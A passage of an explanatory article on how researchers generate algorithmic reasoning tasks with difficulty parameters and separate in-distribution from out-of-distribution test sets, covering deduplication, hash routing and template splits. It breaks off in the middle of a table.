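# In-distribution and out-of-distribution test splits for algorithmic reasoning tasks with difficulty parameters

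## Task generators, difficulty parameters and test splits

Algorithmic reasoning tasks are questions that anyone could answer by following a fixed procedure, such as continuing a number sequence, working out a quantity in a word problem, or predicting what a short program will print. Researchers use them to train and test language models, and rarely write the questions by hand. Instead, a program called a generator takes a random seed and settings that control difficulty, and returns a question with its correct answer.

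Since one program can generate both the training and test questions, its user has to choose how the two sets should differ. The test can contain new questions of the same kind as the training data. It can also contain questions deliberately left out of training, with more steps, larger numbers or an unfamiliar rule. A good score on the first kind suggests that a model has learned more than the particular questions it trained on. Finding out whether its method also works on longer or less familiar questions requires testing it on the second kind.

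### What goes into a generator and what comes out

A generator takes a level and a seed and produces an instance, which is one question with its answer. A difficulty parameter is a setting that should make instances easier or harder, such as the number of operations in a calculation, and a level gives a value to every difficulty parameter. The seed is a whole number that fixes the random choices. The same level and seed always give the same instance, and a new seed normally gives a new instance at the same level. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026), whose tasks concern arguments that later evidence can overturn, defines each instance as a function of a task, a level, a seed and two settings that govern which of two conflicting arguments prevails.

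Task generators usually output other information along with each question and answer. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) is a library of over a hundred generators, and its prime factorisation generator is typical. At the default level, it picks a number from 2 to 1,000. One instance contains a question about the prime factorisation of 656, the answer 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 41, and a record of the number, its factors and the range 2 to 1,000. Researchers can use these records to sort the instances by level later. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) also attaches a scoring function, because many tasks have several right answers. For example, a planning puzzle may have two equally good solutions, but the generator stores only one. The scorer therefore carries out the model's plan and accepts it if it works.

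The simplest way to get a correct answer is to build an expression, evaluate it and store the result. Often it is better to choose the answer first and build a question to fit it, as Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) did for most question types in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*. They generated school mathematics questions and found that unplanned random draws make poor ones. A product of random fractions is zero if any factor is zero, and two random linear equations rarely have whole-number solutions. Deveci and colleagues instead filter the questions after generating them. The generator drafts a candidate, a symbolic engine computes the correct answer, and the program discards any candidate that doesn't show the feature the task is about.

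Continuing a number sequence has little practical use, but researchers like such tasks because a generator can supply as many questions as they need, along with the answers. They can also change one property of the questions while keeping the others fixed. Saxton and colleagues add that results can be broken down by question type.

Two of these advantages, correct answers and control over difficulty, are weaker than they look. Stored answers are reliable only if the generator's code is correct. Sileo and colleagues audited other people's generators and confirmed serious defects in 13 of the 105 tasks in Reasoning Gym and in nine generators of SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. One of the nine makes futoshiki puzzles, number grids with "less than" and "greater than" signs between some of the cells. It chose each sign at random without checking the numbers on either side, so with the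 default four signs only about one puzzle in sixteen agrees with its stored answer. Difficulty levels describe how an instance is built, and a model may not find them hard in the order their designer expected. Deveci and colleagues note that their own fifteen levels represent increasing structural richness, not calibrated difficulty.

### Three example tasks

The number-sequence task uses the rule

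next term = p × last term + q.

With first term 2, p = 3 and q = −1, the question shows 2, 5, 14, 41 and the answer is 122. A solver who knows the form of the rule can recover p and q. Subtracting neighbouring terms removes q, so p is the ratio of successive differences, (14 − 5) / (5 − 2) = 3. Then q = 5 − 3 × 2 = −1, and the fourth term serves as a check, since 3 × 14 − 1 = 41. The method fails only when the first two terms are equal, in which case all terms are equal, including the answer.

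A solver who does not know the form of the rule cannot deduce the next term, because any number can follow 2, 5, 14, 41 under some rule. The sequence generator in Reasoning Core deals with this by searching a bounded family of rules and keeping a sequence only if the simplest rule that fits the terms shown is unique.

An example of the word-problem task is "Ana has 4 apples. Ben has 3 more apples than Ana. Cleo has twice as many apples as Ben. How many apples does Cleo have?" The generator picks the names, the object, the numbers and the chain of relations, then follows the chain to compute the answer. Here it computes 4 + 3 = 7, then 7 × 2 = 14. An obvious difficulty parameter is the length of the chain. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) uses similar problems, in which every sentence relates a new person to an earlier one, and defines difficulty as the number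 of inference steps, which is two in this example.

In the program-output task the model has to predict what this code prints:

```
x = 3
for i in range(4):
    x = x + 2
print(x)
```

If a program sets x to 3 and then adds 2 to it in a loop that runs four times, the final value of x is 11. The generator can get this answer by running the program. Difficulty parameters might include the number of loop iterations, the size of the numbers, or the depth of loop nesting. Some random programs are trivial, like products with a zero factor, so the code-execution generator in Reasoning Core discards those that return a constant, return their input unchanged or finish too quickly.

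The number-sequence generator multiplies each term by p and adds q to get the next term. A level consists of a value of p, a range for q, a range for the first term and a number of terms to show. There are three levels, with p equal to 1, 2 or 3. In all three, q is a whole number from −9 to 9, the first term is a whole number from 1 to 9, and the question shows four terms and asks for the fifth. Within a level, the seed picks q and the first term, with every value in each range equally likely. For example, the sequence 2, 5, 14, 41 belongs to the level p = 3, and the seed picked 2 as the first term and −1 as q.

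### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

The training region is the set of levels from which the training instances come. For a model trained on the sequence generator exactly as specified, the region consists of the generator's three levels. A sequence with p = 4, a sequence with q = 12 and a question that shows six terms each lie outside it.

An in-distribution (ID) test set consists of new instances that the generator draws from the training region in the same way as it drew the training data, with the same proportion of each difficulty level. Suppose eight in ten training sequences had p = 1. A test set with equal shares of p = 1, 2 and 3 would contain no unfamiliar level, but a model's average score on it could differ from its score on a true ID test set just because the mixture differs.

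Learning theory gives a reason to expect good ID scores from a model that fits its training data with a simple rule. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, restate the standard result. Take a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with n random training examples, and let k be the length of that rule in bits. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

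(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a rule of 100 bits, 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.7 per cent. This guarantee applies only to the source distribution. Two rules can both fit every training example but give different answers outside it, and the bound holds for both.

Suppose a model is trained only on p = 1 from the sequence generator, where each term is the previous one plus a constant. The rule "repeat the last step" is then right on every possible ID question. Given 2, 5, 14, 41, the rule adds the last step, 27, and answers 68 instead of 122. At p = 2 and p = 3, it is wrong on every sequence except constant ones. A rule like this, which gives right answers in the training region without being the intended procedure, is a shortcut. No ID test set for p = 1, however large, could distinguish it from the intended procedure.

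An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set contains instances from levels, combinations, rules or task types that the training data leave out. For the full sequence generator, p = 4 is a new level, as in the sequence 2, 7, 27, 107, with answer 427. If training had included negative q only with p = 1 and p = 2, negative q with p = 3 would be a new combination of familiar values. A sequence in which each term is the sum of the two before it follows a new rule. Predicting what a program prints is a new task type.

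Some authors draw the line more generously. Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical Attention*, compare a training distribution with any distinct test distribution. The OOD risk of a model h is its average loss on the test distribution D,

R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D,

where ℓ measures how bad the answer h(x) is when the correct answer is y. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is just the error rate. A model generalises out of distribution when this risk stays comparable to its risk on the training distribution; how close counts as comparable is left to the reader's judgement. Under this definition a reshuffled mixture of the same three sequence levels would already be OOD. That is too weak a condition for most purposes, since a model could pass without ever meeting anything new. In practice Hashemi and colleagues care about specific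 departures, among them inputs longer than any in training and numbers larger than any in training, and both of these fit the narrower definition.

Under either definition, a question is out-of-distribution only relative to a stated training distribution. Questions at level p = 3 are ID for a model trained on all three levels and OOD for a model trained on only p = 1 and p = 2. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), the task is to invert a function, and the training data use 18 functions while a test set uses six others. The paper treats that test set as its in-distribution check because the prompt and the kind of input and output stay the same. The test is OOD if the training region is the 18 functions, and ID if the region is the family from which all 24 functions come. Neither label is wrong, so readers comparing "ID accuracy" across papers need to know which training region each paper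 uses. The labels are harder to assign for a model already trained on much of the internet, because nobody has a full list of its training data. Partly for this reason, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a small model trained from scratch.

### Three ways to make a test set

The easiest method is to run the generator again with new seeds. The new questions come from the same distribution as the training set, so they suit an ID test, but they may also repeat training questions. Stojanovski and colleagues write that procedural generation removes worries about memorisation because no two generated instances are identical, but that can hold only where the number of possible instances is huge. The sequence generator has just 513 settings of p, q and first term, so a training set of a few thousand draws will contain nearly all of them, and most new test questions will be repeats.

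Drawing new questions for every evaluation also makes it harder to compare models, since each gets a slightly different set. Deveci and colleagues therefore evaluate every model on the same 1,440 instances, two for each combination of twelve tasks, fifteen levels and four settings of their rules for conflicting arguments. The generators remain available for producing training data.

A partition splits the instances instead of the seeds. The researcher generates a large pool, removes duplicates, and assigns each remaining instance to either training or testing. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) generates a pool from Reasoning Gym at easy settings, removes questions with identical text, and splits the remainder 80 to 20, with at most 3,000 training and 250 test examples per task. The test questions still come from the training region, so this is also an ID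 test set. The partition guarantees that no test question repeats a training question, but only under the chosen definition of a duplicate. Matching identical text, for example, misses two questions that differ only in a name, such as Ana and Anna.

Of these methods, only keeping a region out of training yields an OOD test set. The researcher chooses which levels, rules or task types to leave out before training, then uses the generator to make test problems from them. Mordig and colleagues train on chains of one to five steps and also test on chains of six to eighteen. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* uses an ID test set and two OOD test sets in its Reasoning Gym experiment. One OOD set has harder settings of the trained tasks, and the other has tasks left out of training, such as counting the primes in a range.

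Different settings can produce the same question. With first term 2, p = 4 and q = −6, the sequence generator produces 2, 2, 2, 2, which is also what p = 1 and q = 0 produce inside the training region. Ranges can also overlap. Reasoning Gym compares finished models on published easy and hard settings for its tasks. For chains of additions and subtractions, the easy setting allows two to six numbers of one to four digits, and the hard setting allows five to eight numbers of four to six digits. Training on the easy setting and testing on the hard one would give a test set that is mostly OOD but includes some ID questions, such as chains of five four-digit numbers, which fit both settings.

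## Choosing the difficulty parameters

Raising a difficulty parameter can lengthen the procedure a solver must follow, or it can make the arithmetic harder without changing the procedure. Both may lower accuracy by the same amount, but a model that loses track of the procedure after ten steps has a different weakness from one that cannot multiply large numbers. Test set designers therefore need to know what work each parameter adds and whether models are actually less accurate at higher settings.

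### What each parameter makes harder

The order of a recurrence is the number of earlier terms that its rule uses. The sequence generator has order one, because each term depends only on the last. A rule of order two has the form

next term = a × last term + b × term before last + q.

Raising the order gives the solver more numbers to recover, two at order one and three at order two, so the question must also include more terms. At order k the first k terms are free, and each later term gives one equation in k + 1 unknowns. A question therefore normally needs at least 2k + 1 terms, which is three at order one and five at order two. If a generator includes only four terms at order two, its questions will have no definite answer. For example, 1, 1, 2, 3 continues with 5 if each term is the sum of the two before it, and with 6 if each term is the previous term plus twice the one before that,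 minus 1.

Even five terms of an integer sequence can fit more than one rule. In *FACT*, a benchmark of over 3.6 million integer sequences, Belcak, Schenker and colleagues (2022) point out that 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 continues with 8 in the Fibonacci sequence, but with 9 if the terms count the possible alkanes, a class of hydrocarbons, with a given number of carbon atoms. The number of terms shown is therefore an awkward difficulty parameter, because extra terms give the solver more to read but also remove ambiguity, so accuracy could rise or fall.

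Widening the coefficient range mostly makes the numbers bigger. The fifth term in the sequence generator never exceeds 1,089 when p is at most 3 but can reach 99,999 when p = 10, although the method for recovering p and q stays the same. Asking for a term further ahead makes the solver apply the rule more times. Getting from the fourth term to the tenth takes six applications at p = 3, but at p = 1 the solver can add 6q in one step, so the same change adds much more work at one difficulty level than at another.

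In word problems, the number of operations determines the number of reasoning steps. An irrelevant quantity, such as a sentence saying that Dan has 9 apples, adds something to ignore but no extra step. Changing Ana's 4 apples to 4,817 makes the arithmetic longer but doesn't change the number of steps. A generator can also reverse the question, as Sileo and colleagues do for some of the word problems in the August 2026 version of Reasoning Core. If Cleo has 14 apples and the question asks how many Ana has, the solver must undo the doubling (14 / 2 = 7) and then the addition (7 − 3 = 4). The number of operations stays the same, but the text no longer gives them in the order needed to solve the problem.

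In programs, more digits make each calculation longer, deeper nesting leaves more intermediate results to keep track of, and more variables mean more values to update. More loop iterations add much work only when the loop body has no shortcut, for instance when it swaps variables in an irregular pattern. If x starts at 3 and a loop adds 2 to it four hundred times, a solver can skip the loop and compute 3 + 2 × 400 = 803.

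### Building random programs step by step

Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained neural networks to predict what short Python programs print. Their program generator has two difficulty parameters, length and nesting. Length sets the size of the integers, which the generator draws uniformly from 1 to 10^length. Nesting is the number of times the generator may combine operations.

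The generator keeps a stack, which is a pile of finished code fragments and their values, where only the top one is within reach. The stack starts empty. The generator then goes through these steps as many times as the nesting parameter allows:

1. Pick an operation at random: addition, subtraction, multiplication, an if-expression, a for-loop or a variable assignment.
2. For each value that the operation needs, toss a coin if the stack has anything on it. Heads, take the top fragment. Tails, or if the stack is empty, pick a new random number.
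3. Work out the result, write the code for it, and put both on top of the stack.

At the end, the generator takes the top fragment and prints its value. A hash of the code then assigns the program to training, validation or testing.

One published example, at length 4 and nesting 2, is 8 × (5051 − 648). In the first round, the generator picked subtraction and two new numbers, then put the fragment 5051 − 648 on the stack with its value, 4403. In the second round, it picked multiplication, drew 8 as one factor and used the fragment as the other, giving 35,224.

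Nesting is an upper limit on the number of operations in a program. At nesting 2, if the second operation needs two values, the generator uses the first fragment with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Otherwise the fragment stays on the stack, and the program contains only the second operation, as it would at nesting 1. The published examples for length 6 and nesting 2 include a program that only prints 948950.

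Multiplication and loops needed extra limits. The networks read each program once, character by character, so the computation they can do grows only in proportion to the program's length, and multiplying two long numbers generally takes more than that. Zaremba and Sutskever therefore draw one factor of every product from the much smaller range of 1 to 4 × length, or 1 to 16 at length 4. They limit loop iterations to the same range because loops can also carry out multiplication, as in one example that starts at 1079 and adds 4729 ten times. They also rule out nested loops.

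Because the limit is tied to length, going from length 4 to length 6 adds two digits to the numbers and also raises the longest loop from 16 iterations to 24. If accuracy drops, the extra digits may not be the only cause.

The trained networks got less accurate as length or nesting increased, but difficulty also varied a great deal within each level. For example, one program at length 4 and nesting 3 prints 7192 unless 7827 is less than 317, so the long calculation in its other branch never runs. All four networks, which differed in how their training introduced harder programs, got this program right, but they all got (1090 − 3305) + 9466 wrong, which is at the same level.

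### Choosing the answer first

Zaremba and Sutskever could build the question first and compute the answer afterwards because every program in their class prints a whole number. Random linear equations, however, can have fractional solutions. For example, 2x + y = 10 and x − y = −2 give x = 8/3. Answer-first generation avoids this by choosing a whole-number solution, such as x = 3 and y = 5, before the equations. The generator then picks the left-hand sides and computes the totals, which gives 2x + y = 11 and x − y = −2. It still has to check the left-hand sides, since 2x + y and 4x + 2y would give the same equation twice and leave infinitely many solutions.

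In the March 2026 version of Reasoning Core, Sileo and colleagues start from whole-number solutions in this way, then mix the equations by adding multiples of one to another. Mixing hides the solution without changing it, so the amount of mixing can serve as a difficulty parameter. The generator also deliberately produces some systems with no solution or several, and marks them as such in the expected answer.

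Answer-first generation is most valuable where questions are much harder to solve than to check. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, a method for training language models on 400 generators, use it for three such cases:

- **Integrals.** The generator builds a random function F, differentiates it, and asks for a function with that derivative. Differentiation is routine, but a random function such as e^(−x²) may have no antiderivative that standard functions can express.
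- **Sudoku.** The generator shuffles a completed grid in ways that keep it valid, then blanks out some cells. Filling cells at random could produce a puzzle that contradicts itself.
- **Hamiltonian paths.** The task is to find a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. The generator puts the points in a random order, links each to the next, and then adds other links as distractions. A purely random network might have no such route.

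Generating a puzzle from an answer guarantees that the puzzle has a solution, but a Sudoku with many blank cells may have more than one, so here too the scorer accepts any valid solution.

In the integral generator, the level sets the number of symbols in F, but the solver sees only the derivative of F. The function x + 3 + 5 has five symbols, and its derivative is 1. The function sin(x²) has four (sine, power, x and 2), but its derivative, 2x cos(x²), is much harder to integrate. Unless the generator filters out cases like the first, a higher level will contain some questions that are easier than those at lower levels.

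### One knob or several

A researcher can test every level in a grid of two parameters, but the grid soon becomes too large as more are added. Four parameters with five values each make 625 levels, which would require 125,000 questions at 200 per level. Many designers therefore add a single difficulty setting, or knob, that changes the underlying parameters together.

Zeng and colleagues set difficulty with a whole number d, starting at 0, which each generator turns into settings by its own rule. The sorting task has a list of roughly 3 × 1.1^d numbers, the Hamiltonian path task has d + 3 points, and another task is to find the minimum of a polynomial of degree 2(d + 1). At d = 10, that means about eight numbers to sort, 13 points to visit, or a polynomial of degree 22. The parameter is meant to let training raise the difficulty as the model improves. By default, training adds the next level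 when the model answers at least 90 per cent of questions correctly at the hardest level in use.

For this purpose, difficulty levels only need to be in the right order within each task, and they aren't comparable across tasks. After 400 training steps on 256 generators, the hardest level in use ranged from 0 to 12 across tasks. An average score "at level 5" over many tasks would therefore mix questions that are trivial for a model with questions it cannot solve.

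Reasoning Core has a continuous difficulty knob. Some parameters, such as the number of steps in a proof, must be whole numbers, so Sileo and colleagues round them stochastically. If the knob setting gives 2.3 steps, the generator normally picks 3 steps with probability 0.3 and 2 steps with probability 0.7, which averages 2.3. This lets difficulty increase very gradually during training, but a model trained up to 2.3 steps has already seen many three-step questions. A researcher who wants a three-step OOD test set therefore has to filter the training data by the actual number of steps, not by the knob setting.

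In the August version, a function computes the parameters from the knob, rather than a designer writing a fixed list of presets. Sileo and colleagues chose this so that users could go beyond any level they had used before, which helps in making extrapolation splits. By convention, generation stays practical up to level 5 for every task, but higher levels may take a lot of computing time.

The weakness of a single knob is that it gives one number for several changes. In the task of simplifying algebraic expressions in the March version, for example, the knob raises the number of variables, the range of numbers and the depth of the expression. An experiment by Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, shows how misleading that can be. They trained small models of three designs on program-output tasks:

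- A transformer, the standard design for language models, can look back at any earlier part of its input.
- A linear recurrent network (linear RNN) keeps a running summary of fixed size.
- A hybrid has layers of both kinds.

One task was to find the final value of one of five variables after n swaps. Another was to find the bit at a given position in a list of m bits. A third combined the two by using the swaps to determine which position to look up, and n and m rose together. The table gives the accuracy at the largest setting, 128.

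| Task | Transformer | Linear RNN | Hybrid | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow n swaps | 23% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Look up one of m bits | 96% | 68% | 100% | 50% |
| Both, with m = n | 54% | 64% | 100% | 50% |

Judging by the combined task alone, the transformer and the linear RNN seem to have similar trouble with "harder" questions. The separate tasks show that the transformer cannot follow the swaps and the linear RNN cannot remember the bits. Raising only n or only m in the combined task would have suggested the same difference. When a single difficulty knob is unavoidable, recording the parameter settings with each instance still lets researchers look for such differences afterwards.

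### Checking that a parameter tracks difficulty

The usual way to check that a parameter affects difficulty is to take a capable model that hasn't been trained on the generator, raise that parameter while holding the others fixed, and see whether accuracy falls. The model needs some general ability, because a network with random weights would score no better than chance at any level.

Sileo and colleagues ran a version of this check on GPT-5, with 200 questions per task at knob level 0 and 200 at level 5. Scores were lower at level 5 for most but not all tasks. If each answer is scored as right or wrong and accuracy is around 50 per cent, the difference between two samples of 200 has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a drop of less than about 10 points could be chance. Testing only two levels also does not show how the levels between them rank in difficulty. Because the knob can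 change several parameters at once, the result does not identify which one made a task harder.

This check can be misleading if the model has already trained on the task. In the combined task of Merrill and colleagues, a weakened version of the linear RNN scored 77 per cent with 4 swaps and 99 per cent with 8. Four swaps are surely no harder to follow than eight, so the most likely explanation is that the shorter programs were outside the training region, which started at 8 swaps.

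Some designers justify an order of difficulty by reasoning instead of measuring it. Zeng and colleagues build their levels so that solving a lower level is always part of solving a higher one. For example, anyone who can sort any list of N + 1 numbers can sort a list of N by adding a number smaller than the rest and dropping it at the end. Belcak and colleagues rank their task types in a similar way. Filling in a missing term anywhere in a sequence includes predicting the next term as a special case, so the hardest fill-in questions are at least as hard as the hardest prediction questions.

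These arguments are sound, but they are about a solver that never fails at the higher level, or about the hardest question of each kind. They don't show how a fallible model will do on average over random questions. Within a task type, Belcak and colleagues measure complexity by the length of the formula that generates a sequence, but this measure also has exceptions. Their grammar for polynomials can produce (x − x), which is longer than x but gives a sequence of zeros.

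Deveci and colleagues give no such argument for ArgGYM and caution that its levels are not calibrated. From level to level, they vary the depth of the arguments, the number of interacting attackers and defenders, the distractors and several other features. The share of questions solved nevertheless fell clearly between levels 1 to 5 and levels 11 to 15, from 57.5 to 35.0 per cent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and from 45.2 to 16.0 per cent for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B.

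The caution is still justified, because a decline in accuracy from the lowest levels to the highest does not show that each level is harder than the one before. Each level has only 96 questions, so the difference between neighbouring levels has a standard error of about 7 points at 50 per cent accuracy. Users can reasonably treat levels 11 to 15 as harder than levels 1 to 5, but they have much less reason to expect level 9 to be harder than level 8.

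ArgGYM can judge the strength of an argument by its last uncertain step or by its weakest one, and this setting is not part of the difficulty levels. Qwen3.8 27B solved 51.1 per cent of questions under the last-step rule and 27.2 per cent under the weakest-step rule. That gap is larger than the one between its scores on the first five levels (50.0 per cent) and the last five (28.7 per cent). A researcher who varied the levels without keeping equal shares of both rules could easily mistake one effect for the other.

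Falling accuracy can also come from a faulty generator. In SynLogic's defective futoshiki generator, each added inequality sign halves the chance that a puzzle agrees with its stored answer, so with six signs the chance would be about 1 in 64. Even a perfect solver would then score worse as signs were added, and the number of signs would appear to track difficulty well. Reading a few dozen questions at the highest level and solving some by hand or with a separate program guards against this.

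### Parameters that saturate or interact

A parameter saturates when raising it no longer changes the score, because the model either gets everything right or is already guessing. The transformer of Merrill and colleagues scored 51 per cent on the swap task with 4 swaps and 28 per cent with 8. From 16 to 128 swaps, its score stayed between 17 and 23 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. On ArgGYM, difficulty saturated even earlier for small models, with Qwen3.5 0.8B scoring zero at every level.

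Where saturation begins depends on the model and how it is run. Sileo and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 50 tasks with extended reasoning, and it scored at least 90 per cent on 18 of them. On those 18 it averaged 61 per cent when it had to answer at once. It is therefore worth trying different levels on several models before fixing the range, and keeping the range wide enough that the weakest model beats guessing at the easiest level and the strongest falls short of a perfect score at the hardest.

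A low score may mean that a level is too hard, but Sileo and colleagues list malformed data as another possible cause. After a short training run on individual Reasoning Gym tasks, a small model scored 5 per cent or less on 45 of the 95 tasks. It is hard to tell from scores near zero whether a task is sound but difficult or broken.

Parameters interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose a solver gets each step of a word problem right with probability r, independently of the other steps, and needs every step to be right. Its accuracy on k steps is then

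accuracy = r^k.

If r is 0.99 for small numbers and 0.90 for large ones, going from one step to ten lowers accuracy from 99 to 90 per cent for small numbers and from 90 to 35 per cent for large ones. How much harder ten steps are than one therefore depends on the size of the numbers.

Real errors are rarely independent, but the calculation shows why it is not enough to test each parameter separately while keeping the others at their easiest settings. A smaller alternative to the full grid is to test only the corners, which for two parameters means four combinations: both low, each one high on its own, and both high. If accuracy is 99 per cent with both low, 90 with either one high and 35 with both high, most of the drop comes from the combination, and a test set that raises only one parameter at a time will not measure this effect.

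## Keeping training and test instances apart

Test questions drawn with a new seed may repeat training questions, which a model can answer from memory. Repeats are more likely at difficulty levels that can produce fewer different questions.

### Why a new seed is not enough

The 513 settings of the sequence generator (three values of p, 19 of q and nine first terms) produce 500 different sequences. Two settings can give the same sequence only if it is constant, because otherwise the terms determine p and q. A sequence is constant when (p − 1) × first term + q = 0, which happens for nine settings at p = 1, nine at p = 2 and four at p = 3. These 22 settings produce nine sequences, from 1, 1, 1, 1 to 9, 9, 9, 9, so 13 of them are repeats.

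Suppose a researcher draws N training questions with every setting equally likely, then changes the seed and draws a test question. Each training draw misses the setting of the test question with probability 1 − 1/513. The chance that at least one training draw used the same setting is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/513)^N.

The expected share of test questions that also appear in training is about 18 per cent for 100 training questions, 86 per cent for 1,000 and almost 100 per cent for 10,000. The new seed doesn't help, since it only changes the order in which the generator draws the same 513 settings. A lookup table of 1,000 training questions and their answers would score about 86 per cent on the new test set, although it cannot continue any sequence it hasn't stored.

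### Comparing question texts

The simplest remedy is to remove every test question whose text also appears in the training data. For sequences, this works better than comparing settings, because it also catches the 13 settings that repeat a constant sequence. However, it misses questions that differ only in a name, as with Ana and Anna. A generator with 100 names for the three people in the problem about Ana's apples can produce 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 versions of it. All of them ask for 2 × (4 + 3), and a filter for identical texts would keep them all.

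Number sequences have a less obvious leak. The question 2, 5, 14, 41 has the answer 122. Starting the same sequence one term later gives the question 5, 14, 41, 122, which has a different text and a different answer, 365. If that question is in the training data, a model that has memorised the string "5, 14, 41, 122" can complete 2, 5, 14, 41 correctly without working out the rule. The generator can produce a shifted copy for 159 of its 500 sequences. If a random 80 per cent of the sequences go into training, shifted copies in the training data will contain the answers to about a quarter of the test questions.

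Comparing texts also requires a list of all the training questions, which is inconvenient when a generator produces them during training. A hash function makes the list unnecessary. It turns a text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Zaremba and Sutskever divided the hash of each program by 3 and used the remainder to assign the program to the training, validation or test set. Every copy of a program therefore lands in the same set, whenever the generator produces it. The hash function has to stay the same throughout the project. Python's built-in one is unsuitable because by default it gives the same text a different number each time Python starts.

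Hash routing guarantees that no text appears in two sets, but it has the same blind spot as the text filter. One of the published programs is:

```
i = 8827
c = (i - 5347)
print((c + 8704) if 2641 < 8500 else 5308)
```

The program prints 12184. Renaming i to k changes the hash, and so does replacing 5308, a number the program never uses. If the original is in the training set, each altered copy has a one-in-three chance of landing in the test set, even though it does the same calculation and gives the same answer.

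### Bounding the chance of a repeat

Saxton and colleagues generated 2 million training questions and 100,000 test questions for each question type. They kept the two sets apart mainly by making the test generator so varied that it would rarely produce a question from the training data. They hashed the finished questions only in a few cases, noting that this does not work in general because the same question can be worded differently. For example, "Calculate 3 + 5" and "What is 3 plus 5?" have unrelated hashes.

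Suppose the training data contain M questions, and the test generator produces any particular question with probability at most b. The chance that a test question matches any of the M training questions is then at most M × b. With M = 2 × 10^6 and b = 10^−8, that is 0.02, so on average at most 2 per cent of the test questions, or 2,000 of the 100,000, have already appeared in training. The bound holds however the training questions were drawn, even if some appear there thousands of times.

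The generator needs enough random choices to make b small enough. If a question contains several integers and the generator picks each one independently from a set of equally likely values, the probability of any particular list of integers is 1 divided by the product of the set sizes. Two integers from sets of 10,000 give a probability of 10^−8, and so do four integers from sets of 100. A question has the same probability as its list only if no other list produces the same question. In the sequence generator, three settings produce 2, 2, 2, 2, so that sequence has probability 3/513 instead of 1/513.

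Making each question less likely to repeat may also make the questions harder. To lower the probability of each question to 10^−8 with three values of p, the sequence generator would need about 5,800 values each for q and the first term, and most of its questions would then contain numbers of four or more digits. Saxton and colleagues give each generator an input α, which limits the probability of any question to at most 10^−α. They typically drew α between 3 and 10 for training and fixed it at 8 for testing. Most training questions therefore come from less varied settings than the test questions, so the test set is not strictly ID, although its α is within the training range.

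This method covers reworded questions, provided the bound applies to the underlying mathematics and not to the wording. It allows a few exact repeats, and a test question can still have the same structure as a training question with different numbers. That is fine for many purposes, but the test then can't show whether a model has learned to reason or only to fill new numbers into familiar solutions.

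### Splitting by template

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on generated word problems called iGSM, so that they could control everything the models had seen. Each sentence in a problem defines one quantity, usually in terms of others, and the generator shuffles the sentences. The generator also writes a step-by-step solution that gives each quantity a random letter. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small.

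To find the template of a problem, Ye and colleagues start from its solution and make three replacements:

- Every number becomes 0.
- The letters become a, b, c and so on, in order of appearance.
- The name of each quantity becomes its type. An "instance" quantity has its own sentence in the problem, while an "abstract" one is a total that the solver has to infer, such as the number of classrooms in a school.

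In this format, the solution to the problem about Ana's apples might be x = 4, m = 3 + x = 7, d = 2 × m = 14. Its template omits the intermediate results and is a = 0, b = 0 + a, c = 0 × b, with all three quantities marked as instances. Changing the names, the numbers or the order of the sentences in the question does not affect the template. The solution contains only necessary steps, so the template also excludes irrelevant quantities.

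Ye and colleagues then hash the template instead of the question and take the result modulo 23. Problems with a remainder below 17 are used for training and the rest for testing, so no template appears in both sets. On average, 17/23 of the templates (about 74 per cent) go to training. On test problems no longer than those in training, the main model got at least 99 per cent of the solutions completely right. It had never seen these templates, so it cannot have done this by recalling them whole.

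The number of templates also matters, because a model could memorise a small number of them. Listing them all is impractical, so Ye and colleagues use the birthday paradox to estimate a lower bound from how often templates repeat in a random sample. If there are T equally likely templates, a sample of M problems contains about M²/(2T) matching pairs. With a billion templates, 100,000 problems should contain about five matches, so if they contain none, there are probably more than a billion templates. The lower bound still holds if some templates are more likely than others, because that makes matches more likely.

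The estimates are at least 7 billion templates for problems with 15 operations, and at least 90 trillion for those with 21. The model has about 100 million parameters, far too few to store them all. However, these figures overstate the number of different problems, because the template keeps the order of the solution steps. Suppose Ana has 4 apples, Ben has 3 more than Ana, Dan has 9, and the question asks how many Ben and Dan have together. The solution can start with Ana or with Dan:

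- Starting with Ana, the template is a = 0, b = 0 + a, c = 0, d = b + c.
- Starting with Dan, it is a = 0, b = 0, c = 0 + b, d = c + a.

The two templates have different hashes, so there is about a 39 per cent chance that one is in the training set and the other in the test set. Always choosing the same order, such as the one that comes first alphabetically, would prevent this.

Ready-made question sets can also leak templates between training and test. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) describes small models trained on solutions written by a larger one, mostly with a random 70/30 split of the questions. Many of the datasets contain groups of questions that share a template, and a random split puts questions from the same group in both the training and test sets. In a further test that kept the templates separate, the small models still did not appear to rely on matching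 them, for example on questions about calendar dates. A template leak is therefore a reason to run a stricter test, but it does not prove that the original score was inflated.

### Writing instances in a standard form

A template is one kind of canonical form, a standard way of writing instances that makes equivalent ones look the same. Once every instance has a canonical form, a researcher can remove duplicates or hash the forms as with plain text. The hard part is deciding which instances count as equivalent. A canonical form should at least ignore what Stojanovski and colleagues call stylistic parameters, which are settings such as variable names, number formats and the framing of a problem that change the presentation but not the difficulty. The form is usually easier to build from the record that the generator stores with each instance than from the text.

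For the sequence generator, there are three natural choices:

| Canonical form | Number of groups | What a test question can still share with training |
|---|---|---|
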